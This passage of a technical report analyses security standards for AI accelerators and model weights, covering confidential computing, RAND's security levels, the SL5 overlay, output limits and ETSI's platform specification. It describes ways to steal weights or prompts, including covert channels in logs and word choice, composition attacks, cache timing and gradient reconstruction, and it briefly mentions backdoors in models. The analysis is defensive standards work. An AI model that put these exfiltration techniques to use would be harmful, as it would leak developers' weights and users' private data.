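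A list of approved log fields is not enough, because a malicious enclave program could hide information in a field meant for a processing time. If the field holds a 32-bit number, eight log entries could carry a 256-bit key. Reviewers also have to check how the program calculates each value, and operators can round values or combine them over many requests before releasing them.

The key broker should refuse any machine with debugging enabled. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that if an enclave in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too. Developers still need to investigate faults, so a test machine should use a different key and a model whose loss would not matter. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes non-sensitive sample models and keys for such testing, with both positive and negative tests. A negative test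 confirms that an unapproved machine gets no key, a case that NIST's demonstration did not cover.

### Batches and cached context

The white paper mentions cached prompts only briefly and does not address batching, although both are central to serving a large model cheaply. In a batch, the accelerator reads each part of the weights from HBM once and uses it for many users' requests, so those users' data is in the same TEE at the same time. The hardware keeps the host out, but only the serving software separates the hospital's records from another customer's prompt. A single indexing error in that software could send one customer part of another's answer.

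Giving every user a separate machine would remove this risk but would be prohibitively expensive, partly because confidential computing adds the most overhead to small batches. Apple lets users share inference software but restarts it after a short time, and does the initial parsing of each request in a separate process. A standard could require similar limits, and tests that send marked data from many simulated customers and check every answer for another customer's marks.

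Caching can also leak data, even when the software is correct. Services often save the processed form of a long prompt so that later requests with the same beginning start faster. Suppose the hospital has submitted a long document and an attacker guesses its opening. If the service shares its cache between customers, a correct guess makes the first token of the attacker's response arrive unusually quickly. By extending the guess a little at a time, the attacker might recover more of the document.

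Each customer should therefore have a separate cache by default. Sharing is reasonable for text that the service supplies, such as a standard system prompt. If the service moves cached context out of the TEE to save memory, it should encrypt that context with a key specific to the customer, and delete the key when the cache expires or the customer requests deletion.

### New machines and updates

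When demand rises, the operator starts more servers, each with another decrypted copy of the weights. Attestation adds little to the startup time. It took 1.2 seconds in the EnclaveX test, compared with the roughly 5 to 14 seconds estimated earlier for loading the 400 GB model in confidential mode. The operator so has little reason to let a server join before it passes attestation. The developer, not the operator, should add each new server's chips to the broker's list of approved chips.

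Apple maintains a tamper-evident ledger of every Google Cloud server in its service. For servers with its own chips, Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data center. A standard could require every operator to keep a ledger, and require photographic inspection only for servers that run the most valuable models.

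Updates need a record that users can check. Google publishes the hashes of its application programs before they handle traffic. Apple adds each release to its log before devices will trust it, but allows up to 90 days before making the software itself available. A harmful release could run for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. Providers should normally publish software before its first use, with a delay of perhaps a few days for urgent security patches whose details would help attackers. Each key policy should also set an end date for the old version, so that nobody has to remember to remove it.

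### Bugs in approved code

Attestation identifies a program but cannot establish that the program behaves well. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) illustrated this with two simulated image-processing servers. Both passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical versions of 27 photographs, but one also kept a small piece of training data, called a gradient, from each image.

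The researchers could recover the input almost perfectly from this gradient. In a simple network layer, *z* = *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the input, the gradient for row *i* of *W* is *gᵢx* and the gradient for *bᵢ* is *gᵢ*. Dividing the first by the second gives

*x* = (*gᵢx*) / *gᵢ*

whenever *gᵢ* is not zero. The experiment used ordinary containers and a simulated root of trust, and it is not evidence that Apple keeps images. The general point does not depend on the hardware, though, because every signature in the test was valid and the client's policy had approved both programs.

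The two programs had different hashes, so a hospital that accepted only the version its own experts had examined would have rejected the second one. A policy of accepting any program in the operator's log would have allowed it. The standard should let data owners set the stricter policy.

Accidental bugs are harder to exclude because experts can overlook them even in the approved version. An attacker who controls the host can send malformed replies to the enclave's network software, which has to process them before it can verify them. NVIDIA states that confidential containers do not protect against application vulnerabilities. Memory-safe programming languages, independent testing and a short list of permitted network destinations reduce the damage from such bugs.

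The limit on outgoing traffic discussed earlier would slow the theft of weights but do little to protect prompts. At 10 megabits per second, the 48 KB gradient that Husain and Nguyen used to reconstruct an image would take 0.04 seconds to send.

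## RAND's security levels and the SL5 overlay: matching requirements to attackers

How much protection a developer's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. Disk encryption and good passwords will stop most amateurs, but an intelligence agency might recruit the technician who services the server. RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, based the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) on these differences between attackers. The levels now shape much of the discussion of accelerator security, including the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

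### Five classes of attacker

RAND began with the attackers. It defined five classes by their resources and skills, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and asked experts how feasible each one was for each class. The scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high), and assume that the target is an ordinary technology company with basic defenses. If *s*(*v*, *i*) is the score of attack *v* for attackers of class *i*, then a measure against *v* first appears at

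level = the smallest *i* for which *s*(*v*, *i*) > 1

An attack with scores of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 would therefore require a defense from SL4 upwards. RAND then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, so the scores alone don't determine the levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
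| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight layers |

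The scores can go out of date. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the third class but doesn't ask for a TEE that resists physical attack until SL4. That was easier to justify before TEE.fail made tapping a server's memory cheap enough for a dishonest technician. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially, so anyone maintaining a standard based on the scale would need to rescore the attacks every year or two.

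The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Three conditions for confidential computing

RAND includes confidential computing in SL4 "when available" and sets three conditions for using it to protect weights. No commercial accelerator server described in public documents clearly meets all three.

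RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attack. Blackwell GPUs have since gained encrypted links, but Intel and AMD still exclude attacks like TEE.fail from the security guarantees for their server CPUs. The sealed chassis in ccAI comes closer to protecting against physical attack, but it is a research prototype. RAND's separate guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, may mislead buyers because it repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access" without disputing it.

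The TEE has to generate the key that encrypts the weights, and no copy of the key may exist outside it. NIST's prototype fails this requirement because the key management system and the broker both handle *K*. On a strict reading, GUARDAIN fails too, because the model's owner shares a key with the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's option of running the key system inside a TEE comes closest.

The condition is hard to apply to a large service. The TEE can encrypt the weights with its own key only after receiving them, so the developer would have to send them under a temporary key that the TEE then destroys. If 1,000 servers each generated their own key, the developer would have 1,000 differently encrypted copies of the 400 GB model, or 400 TB in total. Alternatively, one attested TEE could pass the key to another. RAND does not specify whether this is acceptable, but a standard probably has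 to allow it, provided the key is never exposed outside a TEE.

RAND wants the TEE to run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed, and that releases only the model's response. A developer can meet most of this requirement with attestation and reproducible builds. On an NVIDIA GPU, however, the signature checks cover NVIDIA's firmware, while the software in the virtual machine controls which kernels the GPU runs, so the audit has to cover that software too.

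An auditor has to examine the code to establish that a program releases only the model's response, because no signature can show this. Even a genuine-looking response can carry stolen data. A malicious program could signal a 0 or a 1 by choosing between two equally good words. At one hidden bit per token, it would need 3.2 trillion tokens to leak the 400 GB model, but only 256 tokens, about two paragraphs, to leak the key. The second condition doesn't prevent the key from leaking this way, because a program inside the TEE can access it. To prevent the leak, the key would have to stay in hardware that uses it without revealing it to the program.

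Experts still want more confidential computing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth. None of the three ranked in the top six for cost-effectiveness. A hub of security resources came first on that measure, which is unsurprising because a website costs far less than a new chip.

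The ranking is less independent of RAND's scale than it looks. Several of the paper's authors work at RAND or at Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), where a co-author of RAND's 2024 report also worked. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from their recommendations on red-teaming, audits and standards, and they had the paper independently peer reviewed for this reason. Confidential computing isn't among these commercial interests, so its fourth place is less suspect than, for example, the second place of red-teaming specifications for cost-effectiveness.

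### The SL5 overlay and its wording

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit founded in March 2025, with participants from AI laboratories, government and data center companies. It wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the task force's requirements as an overlay on SP 800-53. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the task force updated it on June 4. The overlay has 43 controls in 10 families, which the task force chose because organizations must prepare for them years ahead. It leaves out most ordinary controls, which later versions will take from existing high-security baselines.

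Thiergart and colleagues design for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", separate areas of a network that has no connection to the outside world. The main intended user is a laboratory whose models do much of its own AI research, so the network has no public chatbot. This makes the overlay a poor template for an ordinary inference service, but its accelerator controls don't depend on the isolated network:

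| Control | Subject | What the overlay asks for |
|---|---|---|
| IA-3 | Identity | Accelerators authenticate each other "without host-mediated trust" and attest their firmware to remote parties |
| SC-28(3) | Keys | Each accelerator has "a dedicated secure element" for keys, which the host cannot reach |
| SC-49 | Isolation | The accelerator itself controls access to its memory |
| SC-8(1) | Links | Accelerators "cryptographically protect all data transmitted over chip-to-chip interconnects" |
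| SI-7(15) | Code | Accelerators run only authorized, signed code |
| SR-9 | Tampering | "Comprehensive tamper protection" extends to the compute cores and everywhere else data is unencrypted |
| SR-5(2) | Acceptance | The buyer tests a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery |
| SA-4 | Purchasing | Contracts list all these features as functional requirements |

SC-8(1) also requires data to arrive encrypted from its origin, and the accelerator must cut off the host's access to memory before decrypting it. GUARDAIN follows the same order, so a stolen CPU key would not expose its weights.

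Current products fall short of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that a Blackwell GPU does not control memory isolation or code checking by itself, because it relies on the CPU's TEE for both. An H100 in its eight-GPU mode would also fail SC-8(1), because its NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

They also warn of composition attacks, which combine permitted operations for a forbidden purpose. One approved kernel might copy data from one part of memory to another, and a second might send the contents of an output buffer to the host. Each is harmless on its own, but if an attacker runs the first on the weights and then the second, the weights leave the chip. Signing individual kernels doesn't prevent this. GUARDAIN addresses it by authenticating the whole sequence, and Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 design for Huawei's chips, which does the same. Alternatively, a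 developer could combine many operations into a few large kernels and verify that these cannot leak the weights, alone or together. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software harder to build.

SR-5(2) is the most useful of these controls for an assessor because it specifies three results to test: the host must be unable to read the accelerator's memory, attestation must produce valid proofs, and the chip must reject unsigned firmware. SR-9 leaves the choice of tamper protection to the organization's risk assessment, so one buyer could claim to comply with a sensor that erases the keys and another with a sticker on the case.

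Testing a sample is enough to find a flaw in the design, which every chip of that model shares. It is much weaker against an attacker who altered only a few chips. If someone tampered with one accelerator in a delivery of 1,000 and the buyer tests 50, the chance of picking it is

50 / 1,000 = 5%

The overlay has a separate control, SR-10, for inspecting critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. A standard for accelerators should state that SR-5(2) does not replace SR-10.

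SA-4 calls for buyers to negotiate security features before tapeout, when the chip's design goes to the factory. This timing is right because nobody can add a secure element to a finished chip. But few buyers are large enough to influence NVIDIA's designs. A NIST document could help by giving many smaller buyers the same list of features to request.

The overlay requires two network encryptors from different suppliers at each connection between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It doesn't apply this rule to the roots of trust in accelerators, although Apple already requires evidence from two independent roots of trust on its servers in Google's cloud. The overlay goes further than most standards on electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal what a chip is computing. Racks that hold the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor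 of 10 billion. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data center standards outside classified settings rarely require adequate protection against these emissions.

### What a limit on output adds

Both RAND and the SL5 overlay call for making the data center's outgoing connection too slow to carry the weights, a defense that doesn't depend on the chip. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware, such as a low-bandwidth cable, to enforce the limit so that even an attacker who controls every computer in the data center cannot raise it.

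Suppose the operator of the 400 GB model permits 1 MB per second of output. Copying the weights would take at least

400,000 MB / 1 MB per second = 400,000 seconds ≈ 4.6 days

and only if the thief used the whole connection and left nothing for customers, which the operator would quickly notice. A thief who took a tenth of it to stay hidden would need 46 days. During that time the operator might detect the intrusion, replace a compromised server or install a patch. The limit works the same way whether the thief got the weights through a flaw in the GPU's firmware, a forged attestation or a bribed administrator, so it still protects the weights after the chip's own defenses have failed.

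Limiting outbound bandwidth also makes monitoring easier. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not handle the data volumes in AI data centers. At 1 MB per second, at most about 86 GB can leave each day, which a security team could plausibly store and search.

RAND's own example is much stricter. RAND suggests limiting a year's output to about 5% of the size of the weights, although it says the figure needs more research. For the 400 GB model, that means 20 GB a year, or 634 bytes per second. Copying the whole model would take 20 years. English text takes up roughly 4 bytes per token, so the connection could carry about 160 tokens per second. If each user receives 20 tokens per second, it could serve eight people at once. A connection limited to 1 MB per second could serve about 12,500.

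This difference probably explains much of the disagreement RAND found among its experts. Some called output limits an incredibly useful tool that hardly affects legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A laboratory that uses a model internally can send less output across the boundary, whereas a public chatbot has to send its users the full text. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending only aggregated results.

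An operator can serve more people by running more copies of the model, each behind its own limited connection, but every connection is another route for stealing the model. An attacker who took a different piece from each of 1,000 copies, at 634 bytes per second per copy, would have the whole model in 7.3 days. One flaw in the shared software could compromise every copy, so a standard should limit the total output of a fleet as well as the output of each site.

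The choice of what to count also matters at SL3, where RAND limits the number of inferences per account. RAND estimates that leaking all the weights at 100 tokens per second would take months. That seems very cautious for the 400 GB model, which would take about 32 years to leak at 4 bytes per token. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts could leak it in less than 12 days, whereas a physical limit on the connection doesn't depend on the number of accounts.

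Four other weaknesses affect how a standard should word the requirement:

- **Keys are tiny.** A key passes through even the strictest limit almost at once. If the encrypted model sits in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can copy it from there at full speed and leak only the key through the slow connection. The encrypted file therefore has to be behind the limit too, or the key must stay in hardware that never reveals it.
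- **A thief may not need every byte.** RAND advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. At 1 MB per second, 40 GB takes only 11 hours.
- **Models may shrink.** RAND concedes that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous. A 4 GB model would leave in 67 minutes.
- **Disks bypass the network.** A technician can carry out 400 GB in a pocket. The SL5 overlay itself uses encrypted physical media for transfers above the limit, so the people who handle those media need close supervision.

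Output limits therefore supplement chip security but cannot replace it, least of all for users' prompts.

### Data centers built only for inference

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that an SL5 facility could be built with proven technology. The two claims are compatible because the new design does much less than an ordinary data center. It only runs finished models, with fixed software, few connections and little physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these restrictions make it unsuitable for most other uses.

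The design has three main elements. It divides the facility into strictly separated partitions, so that a break-in to one doesn't expose the others. Data diodes let data flow between areas in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so an attacker can't send anything back through it. Formal verification proves mathematically that the protocols between partitions follow their specifications. RAND keeps the components minimal, which also makes these proofs more manageable.

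An inference service has to receive prompts and send answers, so it needs at least one path in each direction. A diode on the outgoing path stops attackers from using that path to send commands into the facility, but it doesn't stop the weights from being sent out, so the operator still has to limit or inspect what leaves.

RAND's summary of the design lists partitions, diodes and verified protocols as the means of protection, but no security features of the accelerator. The design probably relies on the chip mainly to compute correctly, and on the building and its connections to keep the weights inside. The claim that construction could start now supports this reading, because nobody sells an accelerator with all the features in the SL5 overlay, and a facility that needed them would have to wait for new chips.

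If this reading is right, the design moves most of the trust from the chip's maker to whoever builds and runs the facility. That suits a government agency with its own guards and model, but it is much less suitable for a developer that suspects the operator might attack, since the operator controls the partitions and could replace a diode with an ordinary cable. The developer would want evidence from the accelerator that doesn't depend on trusting the operator. Even in a trusted facility, the accelerator has to keep one user's data from the next user, and a proof about the protocols between partitions doesn't cover bit flips in the accelerator's memory.

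### Graded levels or one baseline

NIST's overlay for supercomputers is simpler than RAND's scale because Guo and colleagues tailored a single moderate baseline for every system. RAND observes that general security frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from fixed levels so that each organization can set its own requirements. This works well when a company bears most of the consequences of its mistakes. But if the theft of a model could harm the public, a company with an unusual idea of adequate security puts other people at risk too.

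Security levels make it easier to match spending to the risk. A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model would waste money on SL4 protection for its weights, while a developer whose model could help build weapons needs more than measures designed to stop hobbyist hackers. Levels also give companies and regulators a short way to state a commitment. Several AI developers already define their safety commitments partly by the attackers they intend to stop.

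A data center that meets nine-tenths of SL4 may be no safer against a state-backed group than one at SL3, because an attacker needs only one way in. RAND says extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, and it describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A chip cannot reach SL4 by itself, because most of the measures concern people, buildings and networks. A vendor could accurately advertise an "SL4 accelerator" only in the sense that the chip has the features an SL4 data center would need.

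Security levels can be a series of existing baselines, each with its own additions for accelerators. RAND attaches existing standards to its upper levels, with NIST SP 800-171 at SL3, the FedRAMP High requirements for government cloud services at SL4, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information at SL5. The complete SL5 overlay will similarly build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6. The Foundation for American Innovation also recommends adapting a proven baseline until an AI-specific standard exists.

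A single baseline makes the most sense for features built into silicon. An operator moving from SL3 to SL4 can hire guards and slow down its connections within months, but it has to replace any chips that have no hardware identity or key store. Chip makers would also rather build one design than five. It makes sense to expect features such as signed firmware, a protected identity and attestation from every data center accelerator, and to reserve tamper sensors and shielded racks for the higher levels.

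Whichever structure NIST chooses, RAND's scale needs to be extended to cover the integrity of weights as well as their theft. RAND deliberately left integrity out, so a data center could satisfy every SL4 measure against theft and still run a model that someone has altered. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, calls for a voluntary standard from NIST and CAISI that includes checking the integrity of weights and attesting the system prompt, the standing instructions a service gives its model. The SL5 overlay makes integrity an objective alongside secrecy, but only for the highest level. Secrecy and integrity need separate grades because a model can need one without the other. The weights of a freely downloadable medical model, for example, need no protection from theft, but a hospital could harm patients if it used a sabotaged copy.

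## ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms

Unlike RAND and the SL5 Task Force, ETSI has an official role in setting standards, as one of the three standards organizations that the European Union recognizes. Its *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, May 2026) is a technical specification that covers accelerators and the servers around them. It builds on a group report, *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (GR SAI 009, 2023). ETSI's drafting rules don't allow requirements in group reports, so only the 2026 specification has requirements that a product can comply with. NIST's draft SP 800-239 has no such requirements yet.

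### Scope and binding force

ETSI defines an AI computing platform as a "computing platform intended to host AI applications". It may be one server or a cluster, in a data center or at an edge site (a smaller facility close to users). The requirements apply to "the platform" and are meant for its designers, so it is unclear whether the chip maker, the server maker or the cloud operator has to meet each one.

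In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. TS 104 033 has a general part and a part on services specific to AI:

| Part | Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| General platform | Access control, no remote root login, secure boot, protected connections, backups, event logs | Intrusion detection, monitoring of accelerators' health, a safe mode for recovery |
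| AI-specific services | Confidentiality of models in storage and transit, isolated processing, isolation on accelerators, recovery of interrupted training, log protection | Separate keys for tenants, hardware-bound decryption, protection of the link between CPU and accelerator, integrity checks on models, attack detection, model bill of materials |

ETSI reuses the 37 threats from its 2023 report, including an attacker who reads a running model's parameters from memory. Unlike RAND's levels, the list does not specify the attackers' skills or resources, so an assessor cannot tell how much effort to put into testing each attack.

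*Writing World Class Standards*, ETSI's guide for people who draft its standards, advises them to make every requirement unambiguous, complete and testable. Several of the accelerator provisions fail at least one of these criteria.

### Isolation on a shared accelerator

ETSI requires an isolation service so that several tenants can share a GPU or NPU. Only the tenant that receives a share of the chip may use that share, and no tenant may exceed its quota. ETSI recommends enforcing this in hardware but does not require it.

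These details may not be binding, because they appear in passages labeled "EXAMPLE". The drafting rules of 3GPP (2024), the mobile network partnership to which ETSI belongs, class examples as informative. The label is probably a formatting error, since the items use "shall". Read literally, though, the clause requires only that an isolation service exist, however weak.

The specification is also unclear about whether the service should restrict administrators or let them in. It requires that the service "shall provide controlled access only to a restricted group of stakeholders, including administrators".

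An assessor could still test the basic property. On an 80 GB GPU split equally between two tenants, one tenant would try to allocate more than 40 GB, then run the pattern search sketched for SC-4 while the other is still using its half. The evidence would be records showing that the allocation was refused and the search found nothing. The implementer decides how to separate the tenants and whether to protect against timing leaks. An operator could avoid most of the problem by giving each tenant whole GPUs.

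### Models in storage, in transit and in use

The platform has to keep models confidential in storage and in transit. To test this, an assessor would copy the disk, record the network traffic and search both for known weights. The implementer chooses the cipher, and ETSI mentions TLS 1.3 only as an example.

The specification does not make clear which connections carry data "in transit". The general rule covers data sent "to and from the platform", so if the platform is a cluster, traffic between its servers falls outside the rule. The AI-specific rule has no such limit. For the 400 GB model from the earlier example, this difference could determine whether the links between accelerators need protection. ETSI's list of 15 internal connections includes one between the host and an accelerator but none between two accelerators, which suggests that the drafters were not thinking of models this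 large.

ETSI requires "secure and isolated environments" for models in use but does not define them. An ordinary software container might qualify, even though the host's administrator can read its memory. An assessor who searched the host's memory and found known weights would have no basis in the text for failing the platform. ETSI also recommends protecting the connection between CPU and accelerator by encryption, isolation or both, but isolation alone would not stop a device in the PCIe slot from recording traffic.

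An informative annex, which nobody has to follow, describes a stronger design:

1. A protected environment on the host measures itself and asks the accelerator to set up a matching one.
2. The accelerator measures its own environment and sends the result to the host's environment, which verifies it.
3. If the security policy calls for encryption, the two agree on a key.
4. The host's environment tells the management software that setup is complete.

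In these steps, only the host receives the accelerator's evidence. The management software receives just a notice of completion, so a remote developer's key broker has no evidence to check.

### Separate keys for each tenant

ETSI recommends that tenants use different keys and manage their own. The 2023 report by ETSI suggests three layers. If *H* is a key built into the platform, *K*ₜ a tenant's key and *K* the key to one model, the platform stores

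E(*H*, *K*ₜ), E(*K*ₜ, *K*) and E(*K*, model)

A tenant can make all its models on that platform unreadable at once by destroying every copy of *K*ₜ. However, in the 2023 design the platform's management software creates and keeps these keys, so an operator who controls that software may be able to use them. Under the 2026 text, the implementer chooses where to keep the keys.

An assessor can test the separation by requesting one tenant's model with another tenant's credentials. The assessor can then delete the first tenant's key, which should make only that tenant's models unreadable. Comparing encrypted files would prove little, because AES-GCM produces different ciphertexts even under the same key if the nonces differ.

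ETSI also recommends making it "difficult" for a tenant to infer that another tenant exists, but that wording is not testable. A testable version could use 1,000 trials, in each of which a second tenant runs a job with 50% probability and the assessor guesses whether it is running. Random guessing would give about 500 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16, so a score above 550 would be strong evidence of a leak.

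### Decryption bound to particular hardware

Hardware-bound decryption allows only a platform with a designated accelerator to decrypt a model. ETSI intends it for edge sites, where a developer's model runs on devices the developer doesn't control. In 2023 ETSI wrote that a platform "may" support this feature, and in 2026 it changed the word to "should". Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists the feature among the protections without mentioning that it is optional.

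For the mechanism, the 2026 text refers readers to the example in the 2023 report:

1. The management software sends *K* over an encrypted connection to a protected area on the chosen accelerator.
2. The accelerator encrypts *K* with its hardware unique key, a secret set at the factory, and stores the result.
3. When an application needs the model, decryption software on the host asks the accelerator for *K*.
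4. The accelerator recovers *K* and returns it to that software.
5. The software decrypts the model and passes it to the application.

A thief who copies the encrypted model and the encrypted *K* to another server cannot decrypt the model there, because that server's accelerator has a different hardware unique key. But step 4 gives *K* to ordinary software on the host, where anyone who controls the host can copy *K* and use it to decrypt the model anywhere. The model is therefore bound to the accelerator only until its first use. GUARDAIN avoids this by decrypting inside the NPU.

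Both ETSI texts also appear to contain a copying error. They send the accelerator's hardware unique key to a module in the *host's* protected environment, although the two components that exchange the key are both on the accelerator. A vendor that followed this literally would send that key, the chip's most sensitive secret, to the host.

An assessor could test the provision as worded by moving the encrypted files to an identical server and trying to load the model. The 2023 design would pass this test while exposing *K*. A fully testable requirement could read as follows:

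| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An administrator with full control of the host's operating system and hypervisor, and of a second server with the same type of accelerator. The attacker cannot open either server. |
| Property | The platform shall decrypt a bound model only if every accelerator that will hold it is on the model owner's list. Host software outside an attested TEE shall not be able to obtain the key or the decrypted weights. |
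| Evidence | Each accelerator signs a record with its identity, firmware version, debug status, the model's hash and a random number from the assessor. |
| Pass condition | The listed accelerators load a test model and answer correctly. The second server fails to load it in 100 attempts with copied files. Searches of all memory that the host can read find neither the key nor any marked weights. |

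The assessor creates the test model and its key, and hides random 16-byte markers in the weights. If the host can read 2 TB of memory, the chance that a given marker appears there by accident is about

2 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²⁷

so a single match is enough to fail the platform. The assessor has to pause the host at several points during loading, because software may hold the key for only a fraction of a second.

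ETSI's 2023 design would fail the memory search. GUARDAIN should pass, and so might a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU, if the key broker checks the identity of each chip. The test does not cover an attacker who taps the memory modules; that would require a stricter version. The owner of the 400 GB model would also have to list spare accelerators in advance so that the service could restart after a chip failed.

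### Secure boot

ETSI requires secure boot, and an assessor can test it by installing altered firmware and confirming that the machine does not run it. But ETSI does not specify which processors need secure boot, so a vendor could claim compliance for a server that checks the firmware of its CPU but not of its accelerators. ETSI describes a separate boot module for accelerators only in an informative annex, where the drafters replaced "shall" with "should" in March 2026, two months before publication.

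ETSI's example of how to comply does not clearly distinguish secure boot, which blocks altered firmware, from measured boot, which records a hash of the firmware and lets it run. An assessor should ask for both on every processor, with evidence that the processor refuses to start with altered firmware and produces a signed measurement.

ETSI recommends using the baseboard management controller to restore a platform after an attack, but Guo and Tomlinson use the same controller as their main example of how attackers replace firmware. If an attacker has already altered the controller, it could reinstall the malicious code during the recovery.

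ETSI also requires external physical interfaces, such as debug ports, to stay disabled after manufacture, and separately requires access control on physical interfaces. In 2023 it offered these as alternatives. Taken literally, the new wording would require the network port to be disabled, so the clause needs to list the interfaces it covers.

### The model bill of materials

A model bill of materials (BoM) records what went into a model. ETSI's examples are the training and test data, any pretrained model the developer started from, the model's structure, and properties such as accuracy. ETSI recommends that platforms offer a BoM service but does not require it. The application sends its BoM information to the platform, which hashes or signs it and returns a "proof manifest". A platform that offers the service must provide this proof for each record and protect the keys.

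To test the service, an assessor would alter one entry and check that verification fails. A valid proof shows that nobody has changed the entry since the platform signed it, but not that the entry was true. For example, a developer could leave out an embarrassing dataset and still get a valid proof. Evidence that the entry was true would have to come from elsewhere, such as records of the training run.

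ETSI leaves the format of the manifest open, so one platform may be unable to read another's. Its example entries do not include a hash of the finished weights. Adding one would take 32 bytes and let the hospital from the earlier example match the BoM to the model hash in a server's attestation evidence. Because a detailed BoM can help attackers plan, ETSI suggests publishing some entries and restricting access to the rest.

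### European law and conformity assessment

In its announcement of June 2, 2026, ETSI (2026) calls the security requirements "mandatory" and says the specification supports compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act. The requirements are mandatory only for companies that claim to follow the specification. EU Regulation 1025/2012, which ETSI quotes in its drafting guide, defines a standard as something "with which compliance is not compulsory".

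The AI Act states its security duties in general terms. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they meet duties like those in Article 15 by following a harmonised standard, which must be a European Standard requested by the European Commission. TS 104 033 is a technical specification, not a European Standard, and ETSI's technical committee can approve it without the national standards bodies. Following it may be useful evidence of good practice, but does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

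ETSI also maps the specification to a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). That standard does not appear to be harmonised either, as Estonia's standards body gives "None" under "Directives or regulations" in its catalog entry (EVS, 2025). *Polish presidency AI workshop*, by Cadzow, the chair of ETSI's committee, lists a separate report on possible gaps between the Act's needs and ETSI's plans.

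Assessment methods are also unfinished. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that a conformity assessment specification for EN 304 223 was still in development. TS 104 033 has no test procedures, but it includes a form on which a supplier can declare support for baseline provisions from ETSI's standard for consumer devices such as smart home products. ETSI writes that these provisions apply, but also lists the consumer standard among references "not required for conformance". An assessor could not be sure whether a supplier that ignored the provisions had failed to conform.

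### What NIST could adopt

NIST could copy ETSI's clear separation of requirements from recommendations, and its practice of giving the host and the accelerator separate roots of trust, boot modules and hardware keys. NIST could also adopt hardware-bound decryption, provided it specifies where decryption may take place. If NIST mapped its controls to ETSI's clauses, a supplier could use one firmware test for both.

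Such a mapping would need care, because several terms do not match:

| ETSI's term | Closest term in US documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-mediated execution environment (HMEE) | TEE | The 2023 report includes separate security chips and key storage modules, and attestation is not part of the definition |
| Hardware-based root of trust (HBRT) | Root of trust | ETSI's component stores and reports measurements, while a separate module holds the first startup code |
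| Hardware unique key | Device identity key | A secret that protects other keys; a verifier needs a key pair with a certificate |
| AI model | Model weights | ETSI defines a model as a trained "computer program", so a file of weights alone may not clearly qualify |
| NPU | Neural processing unit | ETSI spelled it out as "Neural network Processing Unit" in 2023 and "Network Processing Unit" in 2026 |

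The last difference is presumably a mistake that ETSI can easily correct. The first could cause trouble in a contract that requires an HMEE, because a supplier could comply by providing a chip that stores keys securely but leaves the weights in ordinary memory.

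## The US AI exports program: how regulators and buyers would use a standard

The US government promotes exports of complete AI systems, including the accelerators they run on. President Trump ordered this on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Commerce selects packages from consortia of companies and helps sell them to governments and businesses abroad. A developer's model weights could then end up in a data center whose staff answer to a foreign employer or government. Jang argued that NIST guidance on accelerators would give the officials running the program something specific to ask for.

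### The packages and their security requirements

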